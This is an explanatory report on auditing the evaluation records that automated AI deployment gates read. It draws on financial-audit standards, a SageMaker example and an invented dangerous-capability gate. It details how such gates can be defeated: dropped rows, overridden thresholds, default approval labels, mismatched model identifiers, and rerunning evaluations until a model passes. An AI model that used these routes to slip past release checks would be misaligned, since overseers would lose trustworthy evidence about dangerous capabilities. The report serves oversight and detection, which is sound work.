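# Reliability of evaluation results used as inputs to automated deployment gates

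## What an automated deployment gate reads, and how auditors treat such data

An automated deployment gate is a software check that compares recorded data about an AI model with a rule, then either lets the model move towards release or stops it. The data usually come from evaluations, which are sets of tasks that developers give a model to measure what it can do, how often it errs, or whether it could help someone do harm. For example, a gate might pass a model if it answers enough questions correctly, or only if it fails most of a set of dangerous tasks.

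An automated deployment gate reads only the evaluation record, which is produced from the model's behaviour in several steps. A mistake at any of these steps reaches the gate as an ordinary-looking number. First, an evaluation run executes the test tasks on one model in one configuration. A scorer, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether each output counts as a success. The run produces an evaluation log, a detailed file with every task, output, score and error. A program or a person then uses the log to create the evaluation record, which consists of the summary score and its metadata and is stored where the gate can read it. A gate input is any score, count, label, identifier or date that the gate reads when it decides.

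Financial auditors face a similar problem. Much of their evidence consists of reports from the audited company's own systems, and they are not allowed to take those reports on trust. Their methods for testing this data also apply to evaluation records fairly well, though not perfectly.

### A gate in Amazon SageMaker Pipelines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service, SageMaker Pipelines, for chaining machine-learning jobs together, and its standard tutorial contains a complete gate. The pipeline in AWS's *Orchestrate Jobs to Train and Evaluate Models with Amazon SageMaker Pipelines* trains a model to estimate the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the animal's measurements. It works like this:

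1. A preprocessing step shuffles the data and splits them into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
2. A training step fits the model.
3. An evaluation step runs a script that loads the model, makes predictions for the test rows and computes the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth, so lower is better). The script writes the result to a file, `evaluation.json`.
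4. A condition step takes one number from that file, at the path `regression_metrics.mse.value`, and checks whether it is less than or equal to a threshold, 6.0 by default.
5. If it is, the pipeline registers the model. If not, a fail step ends the run with an error message.

Registration matters because it puts a versioned package into the SageMaker Model Registry, the catalogue from which deployment can proceed, as AWS's *Pipelines overview* explains. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Automate fine-tuning of Llama 3.x models with the new visual designer* applies the same pattern to a language model. Its pipeline fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on US securities filings, evaluates it with an open-source library and uses a condition step to decide whether to register it. AWS's *sagemaker.train.evaluate* provides ready-made tools for standard benchmarks, custom scorers and "LLM-as-judge" evaluation, in which one language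 model grades another's output.

The condition step reads very little. It ignores the standard deviation of the errors, which the abalone script also saves. The file doesn't include the number of test rows, the name of the test set or an identifier for the model. The pipeline partly makes up for this by passing the model directly from the training step to the evaluation step, but the condition does not check that connection. The tutorial's text describes a classification report with accuracy and an ROC curve, but the code computes neither, so the documentation is a poor guide to what the file contains.

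Developers can also point the condition at a file in Amazon's S3 storage. According to AWS's *Pass Data Between Steps*, they must then declare explicitly that the condition depends on the step that writes the file. Without that declaration, nothing obvious makes the condition wait for the new file, and it could read an old one at the same address. The path that selects a value from the file must also be right. AWS's sample file holds two numbers, 5 and 10, and the sample condition compares the second with 6.0. Changing one digit in the path would select the first number and reverse the result.

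In the AWS tutorial, the threshold is a launch parameter with a default value that whoever starts a run can override. AWS demonstrates this by tightening the limit from 6.0 to 3.0, but the same line of code could set it to 9.0 instead. The approval status is also a parameter. By default, a registered model waits for manual approval, but launching a run with the status "Approved" makes the model ready for automatic deployment.

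The gate can make the comparison correctly and still act on a wrong number. Suppose the threshold is 6.0 and the test file has only ten rows, with a squared error of 4 on nine of them and 36 on the tenth. The mean is 7.2, so the gate stops the model. If a faulty export drops the tenth row, the mean falls to 4.0 and the gate registers the model. It would do the same if the script had computed 4.0 from last month's model, or if someone with write access had typed 4.0 into the results file. Testing the condition step would not reveal any of these problems.

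### A gate with a margin of eight tasks

This report uses an invented example from here on. A developer tests each new model on 500 dangerous-capability tasks, such as steps in a cyberattack. A model may ship without extra safeguards only if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of them. The evaluation record for the latest model shows 92 successes and 408 failures, a success rate of 18.4%, so the gate lets the model through.

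The gate passes a model only if its success rate is under 20%, so on 500 tasks, 99 successes would pass and 100, which is exactly 20%, would not. Eight more successes would have stopped the release. Those eight are 1.6% of the tasks, or one in every 51 recorded failures. The record would look the same if the model had really succeeded 100 times and the scorer had missed 8% of those successes.

Because a low score opens this gate, a crashed tool or a scorer that rejects a valid solution makes the model look safer. If the gate required a high score, the same faults would tend to hold back a good model, and its developers would have a strong incentive to find the cause. No one has as strong an incentive to investigate 408 failures that allow a launch to go ahead.

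### Information produced by the entity

A developer produced the 18.4% figure for its own model. Auditors call such data "information produced by the entity" (IPE), though US public-company standards use "information produced by the company". *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, by the accounting firm BDO, applies the term to whatever an organisation's own systems, processes or staff generate, including system reports, database extracts and hand-made spreadsheets. If such information is wrong or incomplete, conclusions based on it may be invalid even when the auditor's own procedures were sound.

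BDO follows the risk through four stages, and an evaluation record passes through all of them. First, data enter a system, as when a model's outputs go into the log. Programs then process the data; here, the scorer marks each output and a script adds up the marks. A file or database stores the result. In the last stage, presentation, a query or filter selects what the reader will see, and a badly chosen filter can misrepresent sound data. For an automated gate, presentation is the path that selects one field from one file.

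What would it mean for the record to be right? GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual with which the US Government Accountability Office guides audits of federal information systems, sets three objectives for information processing:

- **Completeness.** Everything that should be in the record is there.
- **Accuracy.** What the record says matches what happened, with correct calculations; GAO's own wording also asks for timely recording.
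- **Validity.** The recorded events really took place, belong to the organisation and followed the prescribed procedures.

Many auditing texts mention only completeness and accuracy, in which case a result recorded for a run that never happened is most naturally classed as inaccurate. The two properties are worth distinguishing because a record can have one without the other. A record of a 500-task evaluation could omit thirty tasks and be right about the rest, or it could list every task and be wrong about eight.

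Both properties depend on the systems around the data. IT general controls cover who has access to systems, how programs change and how computer operations run. *ISA 315 the entity's IT systems and related risks*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the international definition, under which general controls support the continued proper operation of the IT environment, including its automated controls and the integrity of its information. GAO distinguishes them from application controls, which are part of a particular piece of software. The SageMaker condition step would be an application control, and the permissions that determine who can overwrite `evaluation.json` would be general controls.

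Weak general controls can undo a good application control. The IT risks in PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a US standard on risk assessment in audits, include unauthorised changes to data or programs, technical staff with more access than their duties require, and reliance on systems that are "processing inaccurate data", as the abalone gate does after the tenth row disappears. ICAEW notes that a general control alone typically does not suffice against a specific risk of misstatement; for example, locking a file does not correct a wrong number already in it.

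### The auditor's two duties

The central rule is paragraph .10 of *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. An auditor who wants to use information that the company produced must test the accuracy and completeness of that information, or test the controls over them, including IT general controls and automated application controls where they apply. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

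The auditor can meet the first duty in two ways. For the invented gate, the auditor could test the record directly by going to the log, counting the tasks, recomputing the rate and checking a selection of the scores. Alternatively, the auditor could test the controls, establishing that the path from run to record prevents or catches errors. Direct testing verifies only the record tested. A developer whose gate runs every week may prefer controls testing because it can support a whole series of records, but that support depends on the underlying access and change controls. One of the PCAOB's stated aims in amending the standard was to emphasise controls over information technology.

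PCAOB roughly ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than converted copies. Applied to evaluations, this would rank the summary record below the original log, and the log below a run the auditor carries out independently. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, according to PCAOB, so five dashboards that draw on the same evaluation record are no better than one.

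The duty about precision and detail matters for the invented gate. If the gate's record held only the figure 18.4%, an auditor could not tell whether the run had covered the whole test set or a quarter of it, because 18.4% fits 92 successes in 500 tasks, 46 in 250, and 23 in 125. Rounding would do less harm in this instance, because a recorded 18% fits any count from 88 to 92 in 500 tasks, and all of those pass.

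Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find understatement or overstatement. Rechecking the 92 recorded successes would test for overstated danger. The gate would wrongly release the model if the danger were understated, and that error would have to be among the 408 recorded failures or in results missing from the record.

### An unchanged control can still have a changing input

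PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, allows an auditor to test a fully automated control once and use that test as a baseline in later years (paragraphs B28 to B33). This is reasonable because a program, unlike a clerk who checks invoices, will keep working the same way unless something changes. In later years the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the specific tests of its operation, provided that general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

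PCAOB calls this strategy "benchmarking". The word has nothing to do with AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for models.

The strategy is limited because an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters outside its own code, and this limit applies directly to deployment gates. PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If the table holds 4% where the loan contracts specify 5%, the program will report $40,000 of interest instead of $50,000 on a balance of $1 million. It will repeat the error every year, even though its code is correct and hasn't changed.

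For a deployment gate, the evaluation record corresponds to the rate table. The problem is greater for the gate, because a rate table may stay the same for months, whereas the record is new for every model. An auditor could sensibly test the comparison once, confirm at each later audit that nobody had altered it, and use the time saved to examine the record. But last year's test of the comparison would give the auditor no reason to trust this year's figure of 18.4%.

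The strategy also does not suit every gate. The factors that favour it include a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, an application with few changes, and reliable evidence of when the programs in use were last compiled. The SageMaker gate only partly fits these criteria. Its condition is in a pipeline definition that an auditor can read and compare with an earlier version. But the threshold can change at launch without any change to the definition, so the auditor would need each run's parameters as well as the code.

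Baselines also become outdated. The PCAOB's reasons for setting a new one include the consequences of an error and changes in the conditions that the control assumes. It gives the example of a control designed for a file with only positive amounts, which stops being effective once negative amounts appear. A gate could fail in the same way if its programmers assumed that every task ends in success or failure, and a later test set produced tasks that end in neither.

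In the same standard, the PCAOB warns auditors that they cannot infer a control's effectiveness from the absence of detected misstatements and must test the control directly. Similarly, it is only mildly reassuring if a developer's gate has never released a model that later proved dangerous, because a gate using inaccurate evaluation results would have the same record if the models were harmless.

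### Where the analogy holds, and what frontier developers might do

These are financial-audit standards, so they apply to AI evaluations only by analogy. AS 2201 governs the audit of management's assessment of internal control over financial reporting, which the auditor combines with an audit of the financial statements. It does not require an AI developer to test an evaluation record, and a clean opinion on a developer's accounts is not evidence about its model evaluations. GAO's manual is somewhat more applicable because its method is technology-neutral and auditors may use it to judge the reliability of system-produced information in any type of engagement. However, GAO wrote it for audits of federal bodies and programmes, and of organisations that handle information for them.

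The analogy is strongest on whether a record matches the events it describes, and weaker elsewhere. An invoice total has one right value, but a language model can succeed on different tasks each time it attempts the same set, so a second run with 95 successes would not prove that the recorded 92 was false. Checking IPE also cannot establish whether the 500 tasks measure the danger that the policy is about, because the record of a poor test can still be complete and accurate.

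In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of the most advanced models adopt internal audit, a function that reports to the board and gives it independent assurance about risk controls. They divide the work into three levels. The model level covers evaluation validity, meaning roughly whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what a model can really do. The system level covers access controls and logging. The governance level covers release gates, escalation and the power to override controls.

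Their sample documents suggest how much priority they give to evaluations. An illustrative risk register rates the risk that a dangerous-capability evaluation misses a material capability at 10, with a rising trend, and the risk that a state steals model weights at 15. An illustrative audit plan sets aside 100 days in the first quarter for evaluating cyber capabilities. Gomez and colleagues also suggest specific control tests, in which auditors would confirm that evaluators tried rigorously to draw out the model's abilities and that the results accurately reflect them. Auditors would also verify cryptographically that the model in production is the version that went through safety evaluation, and compare actual deployment decisions with the company's stated numerical thresholds.

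All this is a proposal with made-up examples, and the paper reports no audit of a real gate. It does warn that if auditors examine only governance, oversight can look sound on paper while technical controls fail. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented risk registers and policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 breach. The researchers argue that auditors without technical information, such as evaluation results and system logs, should offer only limited assurance.

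The proposal leaves a gap between the layers. One of its example tests checks whether the evaluation results are sound, and another checks whether the deployment decision obeyed the threshold, but none checks a recorded score against its log. In the invented case, evaluators could have run an excellent evaluation with 100 successes, and the gate could have correctly applied the 20% rule to a record that showed 92.

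## Listing the inputs and tracing each to its source

If the evaluators saw 100 successes and the gate read 92, eight were lost between the run and the record. To find them, an auditor needs a list of every input the gate reads and a way to trace each one back to what it describes.

The list of inputs should come from the gate's code and settings, because policy documents and dashboards may describe fields that the gate ignores. The auditor also needs to know what the gate does when a field is empty. Many programs substitute a default, so a missing error count can become a zero. Running a copy of the gate on a record without that field would show how the gate handles it.

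Suppose the invented gate reads ten fields from the evaluation record. Three of them are the number of successes, the number of tasks and the success rate, which must be under 20%. The gate also checks that:

- the model identifier matches the release
- the task-set and scorer versions are the current ones
- the run made one attempt per task and had no more than five errors
- the date is at most 30 days old
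- a reviewer's label reads "approved"

The 20% threshold comes from a launch setting, so the list needs an eleventh line.

### Following one release backwards, then forwards

Auditors call this tracing a walkthrough. As the PCAOB describes it in AS 2201 (paragraph .37), the auditor follows one transaction from its origin, through the company's processes and systems, to the financial records. The auditor uses the same documents and technology as the company's staff, and usually asks questions, watches the work, reads documents and repeats some of the controls.

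For a gate it is easier to begin at the other end, because the auditor already has a decision and wants to know what it rested on:

1. **Decision.** The pipeline's history should show which release the gate approved, when, with which version of its code, at what threshold, and from which file.
2. **Evaluation record.** The auditor opens that same file, not a fresh export, and compares its ten fields with the values the gate used.
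3. **Evaluation log.** The auditor finds the log behind the record, and the script that turned one into the other.
4. **Scorer.** For a few tasks in the log, the auditor finds out which code, model or person marked them.
5. **Task set.** The auditor locates the task files that the run used.
6. **Model.** The auditor identifies the model, with its settings and tools, that produced the outputs.

If an engineer can explain one of these steps only from memory, the auditor should note this, because there will be no document to test later.

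Tracing backwards starts from what is in the record, so it cannot find a result that never reached the record. The auditor therefore also picks a few attempts from the run itself and follows them forwards, as in the PCAOB's version. One success, one failure and one crash would be a sensible minimum, since the software may treat each differently. The PCAOB also recommends questions that go beyond the single transaction (paragraph .38). Here the auditor might ask who can rerun a task, and which result is kept when a task has two.

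PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) lists shortcuts that audit firms took in this exercise. Some firms only asked and observed whether anything significant had changed. Others relied on what they knew from earlier years, or read a walkthrough by the company's internal auditor that they had not supervised. Such shortcuts seem riskier for an evaluation pipeline than for a payroll system, because the pipeline's tasks, scorers and settings may change with every model.

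### Source data, logic and parameters

Each field on the list has three parts that can fail separately. The source data are the raw facts, such as the 500 marks in the log. The logic is the code that extracts or computes the field from the source data. The parameters are the choices someone supplied to that code, such as which run to include.

Suppose the scorer grades each output from 0 to 1, and the script counts grades of at least 0.8 as successes, giving a success count of 92. If the cutoff should be 0.5 under the release policy, and 15 outputs have grades between 0.5 and 0.8, the correct count is 107. The success rate would then be 21.4%, and the gate would have stopped the model. An auditor who checked only the grades and the script's code would miss the problem, because the grades are right and the script has no bug.

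The inventory below applies this split to the running example. The identifiers, dates and settings are invented.

| Gate input and value | Source data | Logic and parameters | What could go wrong | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes: 92 | Grade for each task in the log | Script counts successes; cutoff of 0.8 | Scorer rejects valid solutions | Eight missed successes would have stopped the release |
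| Tasks: 500 | Task entries in the log | Script counts entries; filter selects the run | Script writes the planned number, but only 450 tasks ran | 92 of 450 is 20.4%, which would have stopped the release |
| Success rate: 18.4% | The two counts above | Script divides and rounds to one decimal place | Script divides by the total from another run | Gate could pass a model at or above 20% |
| Errors: 0 | Crashes and timeouts in the log | Script counts error entries; time limit per task | Script records crashes as failures | With 40 crashes among the failures, 92 of the remaining 460 is 20%, which would have stopped the release |
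| Attempts per task: 1 | Attempts in the log | Script copies the planned setting | Run made several attempts and kept the last | Eight tasks with a discarded success would have stopped the release, if the policy counts any success |
| Model identifier: M-12 | Model that produced the outputs | Script copies the name from the launch settings | Settings name M-12, but the run used M-11 | The 18.4% is not a result for M-12 |
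| Task-set version: 4 | Task files | Script copies the number from the settings | Run used version 3, which lacks newer tasks | M-12 might reach 20% on version 4 |
| Scorer version: 9 | Scorer's code and grading prompt | Script copies the number from the settings | Someone tightens the prompt but keeps the number | Eight extra rejections are enough to open the gate |
| Date: 2 November | Time the run ended | Script writes a date; time zone | Script writes the export date | An old result passes the 30-day limit |
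| Label: approved | Reviewer's decision | Reviewer fills in a form; default value | Form starts at "approved" | Gate accepts a record that nobody reviewed |
| Threshold: under 20% | Release policy | Gate reads a launch setting | Someone launches the gate at 25% | None at 92 successes, but a model with 124 would pass |

Four of the eleven lines give the attempts per task, the model identifier, the task-set version and the scorer version. A script copies these from settings instead of checking what happened in the run. If the run departed from the plan, these lines would still show the intended values, and the record would look right.

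### Ranking the inputs

An auditor with a week cannot examine all eleven lines equally. The PCAOB's AS 2201 ties effort to risk and splits a control's risk into the chance that it fails and the chance that serious harm follows if it does (paragraph .46). The second part is fairly easy to estimate for gate inputs, because the auditor can calculate the smallest error that would reverse the decision.

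For the success count, that error is the margin of eight missed successes, and the record could have missed far more. The PCAOB observes that an account can generally be overstated by no more than the amount recorded, while an understatement can be larger (paragraph .67). Here the record can overstate the successes by at most 92 but understate them by as many as 408.

The identifiers are different because an error in one is never small. If the run used the wrong model, all 500 results are irrelevant, whatever the margin. If the record had shown 20 successes, the scorer would have had to miss another 80, a sixth of the recorded failures, to reverse the decision. The auditor could then spend less time on the scorer, but the model identifier would matter just as much as before.

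Likelihood is harder to judge. The PCAOB's list of factors (paragraph .47) includes a history of errors, recent changes, complexity and how much judgement the control requires. By those criteria a language model that grades free text deserves more attention than a script that counts rows. For this release, a reasonable order would be:

1. the success count, the scorer version and the model identifier
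2. the error count, the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the task-set version
3. the date and the threshold, which an auditor can check quickly against the run's start-up and launch records

The success rate needs no place in the order, because recomputing it takes seconds.

According to the PCAOB alert, checking that someone signed off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review works. The approval label adds nothing to the auditor's confidence in the 92 if the reviewer of M-12 saw only the evaluation record. It adds a good deal if the reviewer opened the log and reread some of the failures, and in that case the auditor should ask for the reviewer's notes.

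One field can also combine parts with different risks. For example, code might mark 350 of the tasks by looking for a secret string that only a successful attack reveals, while a language model grades the other 150. Checking only the first group would be quick but would probably miss most of the scoring errors. The alert describes a similar case involving reserves, the sums a company sets aside for stock it may not sell. An auditor who tests only the controls over stock without reserves has not addressed the risk that the reserves are wrong.

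### How often auditors miss this step

Tracing data to its source sounds obvious, yet professional auditors have often failed to do it properly. The 2013 alert drew on inspections from 2010, in which PCAOB staff found firms that tested a control but not the data or reports it used. The alert gives three examples of the failure, and each has a counterpart in a deployment gate:

- Some firms did not test the IT general controls over the applications that generated the data. For a gate, these would include the permissions on the evaluation platform.
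- Some did not test the logic or parameters of the queries that extracted the data. The 0.8 cutoff is a parameter of this kind.
- Some knew that the general controls had deficiencies and did not address them. An auditor of the gate would be doing this after learning that engineers share an administrator account and relying on the platform's records anyway.

The same passage describes a subtler mistake. Some firms planned to test the general controls, but these did not cover the customised data or queries used in the controls the firms relied on. A reviewer of the gate could make this mistake by testing the permissions on the evaluation platform when the record comes from a script on an engineer's laptop.

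The 2010 inspections covered 309 audits that combined an opinion on the accounts with one on internal control. In 46 of them (15%), the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control, and in 39 of those it also lacked enough for its opinion on the accounts. These counts include every kind of failing, so they do not measure how often untested data was the cause.

The PCAOB's later report, *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), states that about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data or reports, or of the controls over them. A comment form is the first notice of a deficiency that inspectors send to an audit firm, so the 17% is a share of reported problems, and the share of audits with this problem could be quite different. PCAOB staff remind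 auditors to identify both the sources of the data in a report and how the company generates the report, which is roughly what the inventory does for a gate.

Newer figures look better for at least one large firm. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports insufficient testing of data or reports used to check the accounts in one of 64 audits. The equivalent counts were two of 63 in 2024 and three of 56 in 2023. These counts cover only the most serious deficiencies, which left the auditor's opinion without enough support, so they cannot be compared with the 17%. The PCAOB also selects most audits for review based on risk and warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. In one of the 2025 cases, Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of a client's revenue.

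Whether US audits have improved that much is in dispute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the change in the largest firms' results between the 2024 and 2025 inspections "remarkable". International results have worsened. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results from regulators in 52 jurisdictions, and its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports at least one significant deficiency in 35% of the listed-company audits inspected, up from 34% a year earlier and 26% in 2022. That figure covers deficiencies of all kinds, but Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* lists internal control testing among the most frequent.

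None of these numbers comes from AI evaluations. But the auditors they describe worked under explicit standards and knew that inspectors might read their files. A developer's staff reviewing their own gate without such standards or the prospect of inspection would probably do no better.

### Results from an outside evaluator

If the developer hires an outside firm to run the 500 tasks and the firm reports 92 successes, the developer did not produce the result but still handles it before the gate reads it. The PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 for this kind of information, meaning electronic information that a company received from someone else and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must also either test whether the company modified the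 information and what effect that had, or test the controls over its handling.

The audit industry found the paragraph unclear. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents public-company auditors, asked for a delay in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025). That September, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) kept the start date, so the paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. But it relaxed enforcement of the testing requirement. The PCAOB will not object if an auditor does no separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. In reaching that conclusion, the auditor must consider the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information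 and the results of certain other audit work. The auditor must still understand the source and the process.

Three cases in PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) show how to draw this distinction, and each resembles a way an evaluator's result might reach a gate.

In the first case, many unrelated suppliers send PDF invoices, which the company stores unchanged. The auditor can skip separate testing because each invoice is a small part of total expenses and the risk is low. That exemption would be hard to justify for an evaluator's PDF report, even if the developer never edits such files, because a whole release may depend on that single document.

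In the second case, which is closer to an automated gate, a bank sends a daily feed of customer payments and the company's system converts it into another format. The auditor must test this data, and can do so by comparing a selection of payments with bank statements already found reliable or by testing the controls over the feed. If a script imports the evaluator's results into the evaluation record, the auditor could likewise compare the record with the original report, ideally using a copy obtained directly from the evaluator.

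In the third case, a manager downloads tax rates and types them into the company's system. The auditor compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites during the ordinary audit and needs no further test. If an evaluator published its results, an auditor could check a deployment gate's inputs against them in the same way.

A result that the developer passes on unchanged may still reflect the developer's influence. Appendix A of the PCAOB's AS 1105 requires auditors to assess whether a company can significantly affect the judgement of a specialist it employs or hires, through money, contracts or other ties. Auditors must also test the accuracy and completeness of any company data the specialist used. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, so it fits AI evaluators only loosely, but the same concern applies to them. If the developer gave the evaluator access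 to a model with a crucial tool switched off, the evaluator could honestly report 92 successes and the developer could pass that number on unchanged, but it would still understate the danger.

Hosted evaluation services split responsibility between the provider and the customer. The 2024 PCAOB report describes auditors who relied on a service company's processing but did not test the controls that its customers were supposed to operate. The customer of an evaluation platform might be responsible for choosing the right model and task set, and a clean report on the platform would not cover either choice.

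### What the proposed ISA 500 would change

Auditors in many countries outside the United States follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In August 2026 the board proposed a new version of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

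*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter AUASB, lists the main changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which at present they need only consider. They would also have to obtain evidence of reliability by testing controls or by other procedures. The draft names five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which ones matter for the purpose, but accuracy and completeness would still receive special emphasis for information produced by the entity.

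The most interesting change for deployment gates may be the one that clarifies what counts as the entity's information. The draft's explanatory material counts outside information as the entity's if the entity processed it or incorporated it into its own information system. By that definition, an outside evaluator's score of 92 would become the developer's information once a script copied it into the evaluation record. The auditor would then consider the score's accuracy and completeness, as with an in-house score, whereas paragraph .10A focuses on whether the company changed it.

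The other attributes would help in assessing the evaluator's original report. Authenticity concerns whether the report came from the evaluator. Absence of bias would be in doubt if the developer commissioned three evaluations and filed only the lowest score, even if that score was accurate.

The draft would also remove a passage in a related standard, ISA 200, about accepting records and documents as genuine, but auditors would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. It would add no specific documentation requirements to ISA 500. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for final standards. Since the proposed start date is about 18 months after approval, auditors would first apply the new rules to financial years beginning around the middle of 2029.

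## Testing whether the evaluation record is complete

An auditor could reread all 500 results behind the record of 92 successes, find each one correct, and never learn that the developer had discarded an earlier run with 107 successes. *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-generated Reports* (Singleton, 2014) gives an accounting example. An auditor who doubts a list of customers' debts might ask 80% of the customers on it to confirm what they owe. Their replies would support the accuracy of the list but could not show whether it left anyone out.

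A completeness test therefore runs forwards, like the second half of the walkthrough, and Singleton recommends starting it from information independent of the system that produced the report. For an evaluation record, results can go missing at three levels, and each has its own outside source:

- The release policy shows which evaluations the developer had to run.
- Compute-job and billing records show which runs took place.
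- The approved task set shows which tasks each run should have included.

### Required evaluations that never ran

The auditor lists the evaluations that the release policy requires, including the model version and settings for each, and then looks for the matching logs. The list comes from the policy rather than the results folder because the folder shows only evaluations that produced a file.

Suppose the developer's policy requires both the 500 tasks and a biological-weapons test, but nobody ran the biological-weapons test. A gate that only checks whether every recorded evaluation passed would still release the model if it passed the 500 tasks. It would even release a model with no recorded results, because a statement about every item in an empty list counts as true in logic and in most programming languages (in Python, `all([])` returns `True`). A safer gate keeps its own list of required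 evaluations and blocks the release if any of them has no result.

An evaluation can produce a log without finishing. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or someone interrupts it, so users should always check the log's status before analysing the results. A status of "success" means that the run finished, whatever the model's score.

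### Repeating a run until it passes

Losing a run matters because results vary from run to run. Suppose the model's true success rate is 21%, so it should not ship without extra safeguards, and each run draws 500 fresh tasks from a large pool. Runs average 105 successes, with a standard deviation of about nine. The gate passes any run with 99 or fewer successes, and about 27% of runs meet that condition.

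The 27% chance that the model gets through the gate on a single run is a weakness of the threshold, which auditing the record would not remove. But if the developer runs the evaluation five times and keeps the lowest score, the gate stops the model only when all five runs reach 100 successes. The chance of that is 0.73^5, or about 20%, so the model gets through about 80% of the time.

| Independent runs, lowest score kept | Chance that the gate releases the model |
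|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 96% |

This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer who sees 21% might suspect a bug, run the evaluation again, and stop looking for bugs once the score falls below 20%. With up to five attempts, the chance of a release is the same 80%, and every field in the record that reaches the gate would be accurate.

If the developer instead decided in advance to do five runs and pooled all 2,500 results, the same model would pass only about one time in ten.

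Reusing the same 500 tasks changes these probabilities because the tasks are sampled only once, so scores differ between runs only where the model succeeds on a task in one attempt and fails in another. A model that behaves identically every time gets the same score in all five runs, so repeating the evaluation doesn't improve its chance of passing. In an intermediate case, the model might always succeed on 80 tasks, always fail on 370, and have an even chance on each of the other 50. The average is still 105 successes, but the standard deviation falls to about 3.5. A single run then passes about 6% of the time, and the best of five passes about 26% of the time.

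If the model succeeds on task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the attempts are independent, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the tasks. For a given average probability, that sum is largest when every task has the same probability. If the model had a 21% chance on each of the 500 tasks, reusing the same tasks would give no protection, and the best of five would again pass about 80% of the time.

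If the original draw for a fixed task set happened to include unusually few tasks that the model can do, every run will tend to score low. Five scores of about 19% would then be weaker confirmation than they seem, because they all depend on the same draw.

### Matching runs to jobs and bills

To find discarded runs, the auditor needs a record that the evaluation team did not write. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the job scheduler should have a list of jobs with start times and durations. If it runs through a hosted service, the provider will have a bill. The auditor matches every job from the testing period to a log, and every log to a job. Checking only a sample could miss the one run that would have stopped the release, and the list is probably short enough to check in full.

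For example, suppose the only stored log shows that the run used 60 million tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, but the bill for the evaluation account shows 305 million. The other 245 million could have come from about four more runs of the same size, or from debugging. Singleton notes that a reconciliation is valid only if someone researches, explains and resolves the differences in good time. Assuming that the extra tokens were probably used for debugging doesn't resolve the difference, but checking the debugging logs might.

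Inspect allows finer matching because, for several providers, it logs an identifier for each request, including retries, though not in batch mode. UK AISI offers these identifiers so that users can point a provider to a specific request. An auditor could instead take the provider's list of requests and look for any that are missing from the logs.

Some differences have innocent causes. When someone retries a failed run, Inspect creates a new log with the same task identifier and keeps the old one, so two logs for one evaluation are normal. UK AISI's *Changelog* also describes a clean-up option for batches of evaluations that removes logs left by earlier interrupted attempts, so a folder with one log per evaluation may not show every attempt. Until version 0.3.282, released on 19 October 2026, Inspect undercounted tokens when one call to a provider sent several billed requests. A log from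 before that date could therefore show less usage than the bill even if no run was missing.

Scheduler records are weaker evidence than a provider's bill, because the developer produces both the scheduler records and the evaluation logs. They are still useful if another team keeps them, since someone who deletes an embarrassing log may not think to change the scheduler records, or may not be able to.

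### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Unpublished results have already caused a dispute at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that some companies could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when the separate vision leaderboard was included.

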